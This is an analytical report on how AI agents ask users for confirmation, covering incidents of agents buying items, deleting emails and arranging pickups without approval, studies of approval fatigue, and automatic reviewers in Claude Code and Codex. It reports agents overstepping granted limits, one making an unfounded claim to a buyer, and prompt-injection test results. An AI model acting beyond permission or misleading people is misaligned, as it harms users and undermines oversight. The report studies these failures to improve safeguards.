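No public evidence suggests that Robb had set a limit beforehand or that the buyer tried to trick Muse, so the most plausible explanations are that Muse misjudged the action or that Robb had given a broad permission without realising what it covered. Meta could determine which is correct from a log of Muse's questions and Robb's answers.

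Robb might have authorised Muse to arrange pickups, but even a broad permission wouldn't explain Muse's message to the waiting buyer, because Muse had no apparent way of knowing whether Robb was at home. A developer should have the agent check with the user before it makes a claim like that, because the buyer will act on it.

Robb has since told Muse not to agree to pickups without checking with him. Yue had given OpenClaw a similar instruction, and it still acted without asking. Meta could make the rule more dependable by offering it as a Marketplace sales setting that the harness enforces.

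### What a few cases show about frequency

A single incident shows that a failure can happen. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many similar tasks went well, and only the developers have that number.

The unconfirmed purchase of Fowler's eggs is consistent with the 92% recall that OpenAI measured before Operator's launch, since an agent with that recall fails to ask before about one in 12 actions that require confirmation. It would also be consistent with a far more reliable agent. If an agent missed only one confirmation in 1,000, and 100 reviewers each tried three actions requiring confirmation, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one reviewer would see it act without asking.

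OpenAI's reply to Fowler is better evidence of how often Operator acts without asking than the purchase itself. The company acknowledged that his experience wasn't unique by writing that Operator "occasionally" failed to send confirmations, but it didn't give a rate.

Guardio didn't report how many times it ran the fake-shop test or how often Comet bought the watch. Even with those counts, a small test would leave the true rate uncertain. If Comet had bought the watch in one of ten runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.3% to 45%. The varied results still show that one refusal proves little, since a reviewer who saw only that run could have concluded that Comet was safe.

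The published cases aren't a random sample. Fowler is a columnist, Yue works on AI safety at a large company, and Robb reviews technology for an audience. When an agent deletes the emails of someone without a large following, the incident is unlikely to become public. On the other hand, if Singleton is right about the earlier reports, some users blame an agent for actions they had authorised. Details also change as a story spreads. Axios described Yue's agent as deleting files from her Mac, while Yue herself posted about emails.

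A test measures only the situations it contains, so an agent can score 100% and still fail badly in use. Fowler asked for a search, and the agent placed an order. Yue's agent failed only when her inbox became too large for its memory, and the shop in the Comet case was fake. A recall test made up of short, clear tasks on genuine websites would include none of these conditions.

The older cases are also weak evidence about current products. OpenAI replaced Operator's model three months after Fowler's column, and Guardio tested Comet only weeks after its release. Yue's and Robb's cases are probably a better guide to what can go wrong now, because they are from 2026 and involved agents that worked with less supervision than Operator did.

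Developers can learn more from an incident by turning it into a test. OpenAI could run variations of Fowler's request 300 times on a copy of a grocery site with a saved card and a working checkout. If the agent never bought anything without asking, that would suggest a failure rate below 1% for such requests. To test for Yue's problem, developers would need to fill the inbox until the agent has to compress its instructions. They should also send a stop message partway through and count how many more emails the agent deletes.

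## How users responded and how developers changed the defaults

Operator drew opposite complaints as soon as it came out. Futurism argued that an agent that needs approval for every important step can't really act on the user's behalf, because the user has to stay and check its work. The same article quoted a Reddit user who was annoyed that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". Both complaints can apply to the same agent. It might ask before placing an order the user plainly wants, then spend ten minutes on a broken menu without asking for help.

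Developers have mostly acted on the first complaint. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic review, in which a model handles many of the confirmation requests that used to go to users. They had data suggesting that people often approve requests without reading them, but nearly all of it came from coding agents.

### What reviewers found

Futurism commented on Operator's launch without reporting a test. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a writer had Operator look for a laptop, family flights and groceries, and it was ready to pay if the writer approved. When the columnist Fowler gave Operator a similar errand, it bought eggs without asking. Two reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same confirmation rule, depending on whether the model followed it during their tests.

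When Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, ChatGPT agent asked for permission too rarely and ordinary ChatGPT asked too often. In ChatGPT agent's remote browser, they found no way to set permissions or to approve or deny actions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and they couldn't turn the questions off or give approval in advance. OpenAI seems to have dealt with the second problem, since its help pages now describe less restrictive settings for connected apps. The first problem may be less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI had told ChatGPT agent to ask before sending an email, not before opening a mailbox, and the researchers don't report that it sent anything without asking.

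They also found that a setting can give users less control than its label suggests. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for a connected mail tool, and Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't make Claude ask every time. A draft is harmless, but users couldn't know which other actions Claude would take without asking.

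The most detailed account of Comet's confirmation questions is Guardio's fake-shop test, in which the browser sometimes handed the checkout to the user and sometimes paid itself. Guardio is a security company looking for failures, so its test provides little evidence about whether ordinary users find the questions tiresome.

The first accounts of Gemini in Chrome were mixed. Android Authority's *Gemini's new sidebar in Chrome is surprisingly helpful* (2026) found some of Google's new features "a genuine win" and others puzzling or slow. A slow agent makes every pause more annoying, because the user has to wait for the question or come back to it later. Techlicious described a demonstration Google ran for journalists, in which auto browse looked for safari packages and lodging for a family holiday and presented options for review before any purchase. This shows the intended behaviour rather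 than users' reactions.

### How often users say yes

Reviews describe what bothered a few people, but no company seems to have published data on how users usually answer a browsing agent's confirmation requests. Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new users or a new way of counting as easily as from users paying less attention.

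Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request it receives in Codex and approves about 99% of them, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

Anthropic ran a better test of attention by planting a mistake. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

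Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue evidently matters, but it explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. Asking fewer questions might bring the rate back up to 17%, which would still be a poor safeguard. Testers may also have missed commands because shell commands are hard to read, or because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

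Users also write rules that stop the questions altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 problem reports, 80 of which involved actions that users had approved automatically. Some of those users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

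In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly infer that a user who approved 20 messages without reading them is happy for it to send the next one without asking.

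Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they read plans closely enough to disagree with them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous step.

### What changes with experience

As people use Claude Code more, they manually approve fewer actions and interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share rose to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%.

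Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start, and they may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the early caution also came from Claude Code itself, which asked for approval by default at the time.

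Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Few of these seem to have been last-moment attempts to stop a harmful action.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, at 35% of those stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Much of what users experience as interruption is therefore the agent asking what they want, and changing the confirmation policy would not remove those questions.

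### From commands to purchases and messages

Anthropic warns that its findings on Claude Code may not apply to other products, and the warning seems reasonable for agents that handle email. Developers can usually test and review code before anyone else uses it, so they may still catch a mistake that got past the confirmation prompt. Once an agent has sent an email, it is too late to review it. Interrupting the agent is also less useful in a mailbox, because one click can do the damage before the user reacts.

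Shopping agents may also ask fewer questions. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, while a shopping agent that asks only at checkout asks once per order. Google limits AI Pro subscribers to 20 multi-step tasks a day, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Even if every task ended in a single purchase, the user would answer 20 checkout questions a day, well short of the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers had become inattentive.

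The questions are also easier to understand, since most people can judge "Buy a $25 lounge pass?" more easily than a line of shell script. Yan's experiment with a simulated day gives the best available comparison. The table shows how often people approved each of the seven unrequested actions. The first group decided on all 18 of the agent's actions, while the second decided only on the ten that a model passed on to them, including all seven unrequested ones.

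| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when a model chose the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
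| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |

Leaving out the phone call, which most people seem to have welcomed, the first group rejected about two-thirds of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's coding test. The comparison is rough, because Yan's participants answered only 18 questions in about two minutes and saw several suspicious requests instead of one. Some may also have approved the insurance because they thought it was a good idea. Still, we can't assume that people reject bad purchases as rarely as they reject bad commands.

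The second group answered eight fewer questions, a reduction of nearly half, and spent 120 seconds on the day instead of 142. It was slightly more willing to approve the unrequested actions, but with groups of 44 and 34 people, the difference could easily be chance. Asking fewer questions saved time but didn't make people noticeably more careful.

### Claude's new default

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its name for automatic review, in Claude Code before extending it to other products. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. Anthropic said it added the mode because users couldn't start a large task and walk away while Claude kept asking for approval. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator initially had to approve the feature before anyone could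 use it. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week.

Claude in Chrome went through a similar change, and its settings got new names. Anthropic's permissions guide describes three modes:

| Current name | Earlier name | What happens before an action |
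|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user allows or denies it |
| Automatically approve | None given | Claude checks it for safety and asks the user only when needed |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks it automatically |

The names used to describe what Claude would do and now describe who gives the approval. "Skip all approvals" is a clearer warning than "Act without asking", which could sound like ordinary efficiency. "Automatically approve" is a poorer choice because a new user might reasonably think it approves everything, which is closer to what the mode below it does.

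"Automatically approve" is the default in the side panel based on Anthropic's Cowork agent. Before each action, Claude checks for signs that it is unsafe, such as private data leaving the user's accounts or an instruction planted by a web page. The check can use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy of that screenshot. In Claude Code, the equivalent check uses only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so that neither the agent's explanations nor hostile text can influence it. A browser check presumably needs the screenshot because the position of a click doesn't show what is being clicked.

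If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic's browser guide doesn't specify how many blocks trigger this change, but in Claude Code it happens after three in a row or 20 in a session.

Claude can still send an email without asking if the message fits the request and looks safe. Anthropic therefore advises users to supervise Claude closely and review its work, or switch to "Manually approve", when money, messages sent in their name or important files are involved. This advice matters less for purchases, because Anthropic now prohibits Claude from making them, but it is the main protection against a well-written email going to the wrong person.

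Anthropic suggests switching out of the default mode for email, which is odd because reading and answering email is one of the most common things people do in a browser. Many users will never open the guide that contains this advice. Anthropic could have the panel switch to manual approval automatically when Claude is about to send something from a webmail site, so that people get the recommended setting without having to know about it.

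Users can change the mode from a menu in the chat box, and Anthropic says the panel saves their choice. They can also return to the classic panel, where manual approval begins with a plan. The new panel dropped these plans, which is a pity because people seem to read them more carefully than individual prompts.

### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Until then, users could either approve each action outside Codex's restricted environment or give Codex full access. Auto-review hands those approvals to a second Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

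The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that doesn't widen Codex's permissions. The reviewer handles requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders, using the network or opening a new website. It doesn't examine routine actions that Codex could already take without asking. For each request, it receives a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant results and the exact action, but not the requesting agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

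If the reviewer refuses an action, it returns its reasons, and Codex must find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the approval into account, but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override refusals for that kind of action.

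Computer use was an exception in that version. Requests to use a desktop app still went directly to the user, even with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of the feature around the beginning of August, and it is unclear whether it kept the exception. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra applied automatic review to computer-use tasks, so a reviewer now checks at least some actions there, but this doesn't establish who approves the app itself. App approval is also a coarse form of consent, because a user who lets Codex open a mail program hasn't decided which messages it may send.

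When Michael and Roesner tried Codex in the early summer, Auto-review was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. Michael and Roesner preferred this to the hidden review they had found in the Claude chatbot. They complained that the setting covered every tool in a session, so users couldn't let the reviewer handle file edits while they answered questions about email themselves.

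Users also notice the cost of automatic review. In a forum thread titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked OpenAI why the reviewer dominated a month's usage chart, which showed 12,092 turns in all, and whether it could be disabled. One customer's chart doesn't establish typical use, but when a model answers instead of a person, someone has to pay for the model. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team users for the check in Claude Code when it made auto mode the default, though its August guide for the browser warned that the mode uses more of the user's allowance.

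### What administrators can change

A company's administrators can set one permission mode for everyone who uses Claude Code, or disable auto mode. They can also add rules for actions that the check must never approve, even if an employee asks. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give administrators time to review it, and promised to email them before changing the default.

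Some companies have used these controls to reduce the number of confirmation prompts. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, replacing hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because engineers were tired of prompts and had begun to bypass the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode's check is effective, though the figure doesn't show how many of those actions were harmful.

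The controls Anthropic describes for Claude in Chrome mostly restrict access. An administrator can turn the extension off, limit it to listed sites or block particular sites. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health records law, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the general rule.

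Such lists work well for keeping an agent away from patient records. But a company that lets the agent use its own webmail site would need a separate rule for outgoing messages, ideally enforced by the mail system.

With Codex, a company can rewrite part of the automatic reviewer's policy, and its version overrides any version an employee writes. OpenAI advises companies to start from the complete default text. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI suggests first expanding what Codex can do without review, for example by letting it write to one more folder, rather than changing the policy so that the reviewer approves those requests.

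### The case for fewer questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that frequent confirmation requests make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues state this in the heading "Approval friction harms security". Automatic review should then be compared with frustrated users who switch off the protections or approve commands they don't understand, not with an ideal person who reads every prompt.

Anthropic extends the argument to regulation. It thinks a rule requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It considers it more important that people can see what the agent is doing and step in when necessary. It therefore asks developers to build better ways to watch and redirect agents, and asks policymakers not to prescribe a particular form of approval yet.

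There is also a commercial reason, since an agent that can work for hours is worth more if nobody has to watch it. At Anthropic's business customers that adopted auto mode, developers using it submitted about 25% more code changes. They chose the mode themselves, so the difference may only reflect that busier developers were more likely to choose it.

### The case for fixed stops

Supporters of fixed stops want the agent to wait for the user before certain actions, however confident the agent or its reviewer is. Google applies this rule to purchases and social media posts in auto browse, and OpenAI applies it to orders, messages and deletions in its developer guidance. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, and that requests with irreversible consequences could need additional confirmation.

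Users also seem to prefer deciding important things themselves. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use automatic approval only for low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use it at all. These were largely the same people who admitted to dismissing prompts without reading them, so they might not decide carefully.

Users' responsibility for what an agent does is another reason for a fixed confirmation step. Google tells people who use auto browse that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. Anthropic likewise holds users responsible for messages that Claude sends. It seems fair to let users see an email before it is sent if they are responsible for it.

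Anthropic also accepts part of this argument when it comes to coding. It wrote that auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

### What the evidence supports

The strongest evidence for automatic review is Anthropic's test with planted commands. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had let through. Adding the testers' answers to the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In long sessions full of shell commands, asking the user to confirm a command after the automatic check appears to add very little.

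Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

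Only one of Anthropic's published comparisons involves a browser. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in web pages and elsewhere. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so auto mode had almost none left to prevent. Auto-review made a bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. The testers used their own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards built into the two companies' extensions.

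Those attacks are a different problem from an agent that misreads what its user wants. The most relevant figure for that problem is older and worse. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user intended, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, the check took that as consent to overwrite the project's history.

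With email, the same error could let an agent write to the wrong Anna or include a reason the user wanted to keep private. The user would probably notice either mistake if the confirmation prompt showed the address and the text. People and automatic checks are good at catching different mistakes, which is a reason to use both for messages to outsiders.

Doing so need not bring back constant prompts. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask less than once per 100-step task on average. About half of the classified actions came from software work, so the share would be higher for an agent that mostly answers email. But most of the fatigue in the coding data must come from prompts about reversible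 actions.

Blocking suspicious actions instead of asking about them can also stop actions that the task requires. In Yan's simulation, the reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three required ones. Blocking all ten would have prevented every unrequested action, but the agent could then have completed only eight of its 11 required actions. People who answered the questions let it complete an average of 97% of the required actions.

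For actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a file or archiving a message, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards. Yan also suggests turning repeated answers into a narrow rule that the user confirms, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Because many approvals are reflexive, the agent should propose such a rule only for recipients whose messages the user has opened or edited.

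Anthropic has also made automatic review the default in the browser, though it notes that the figures it published in support are specifically for Claude Code. It could test whether they hold in the browser by repeating its experiment there, with a wrong recipient in place of a dangerous command.
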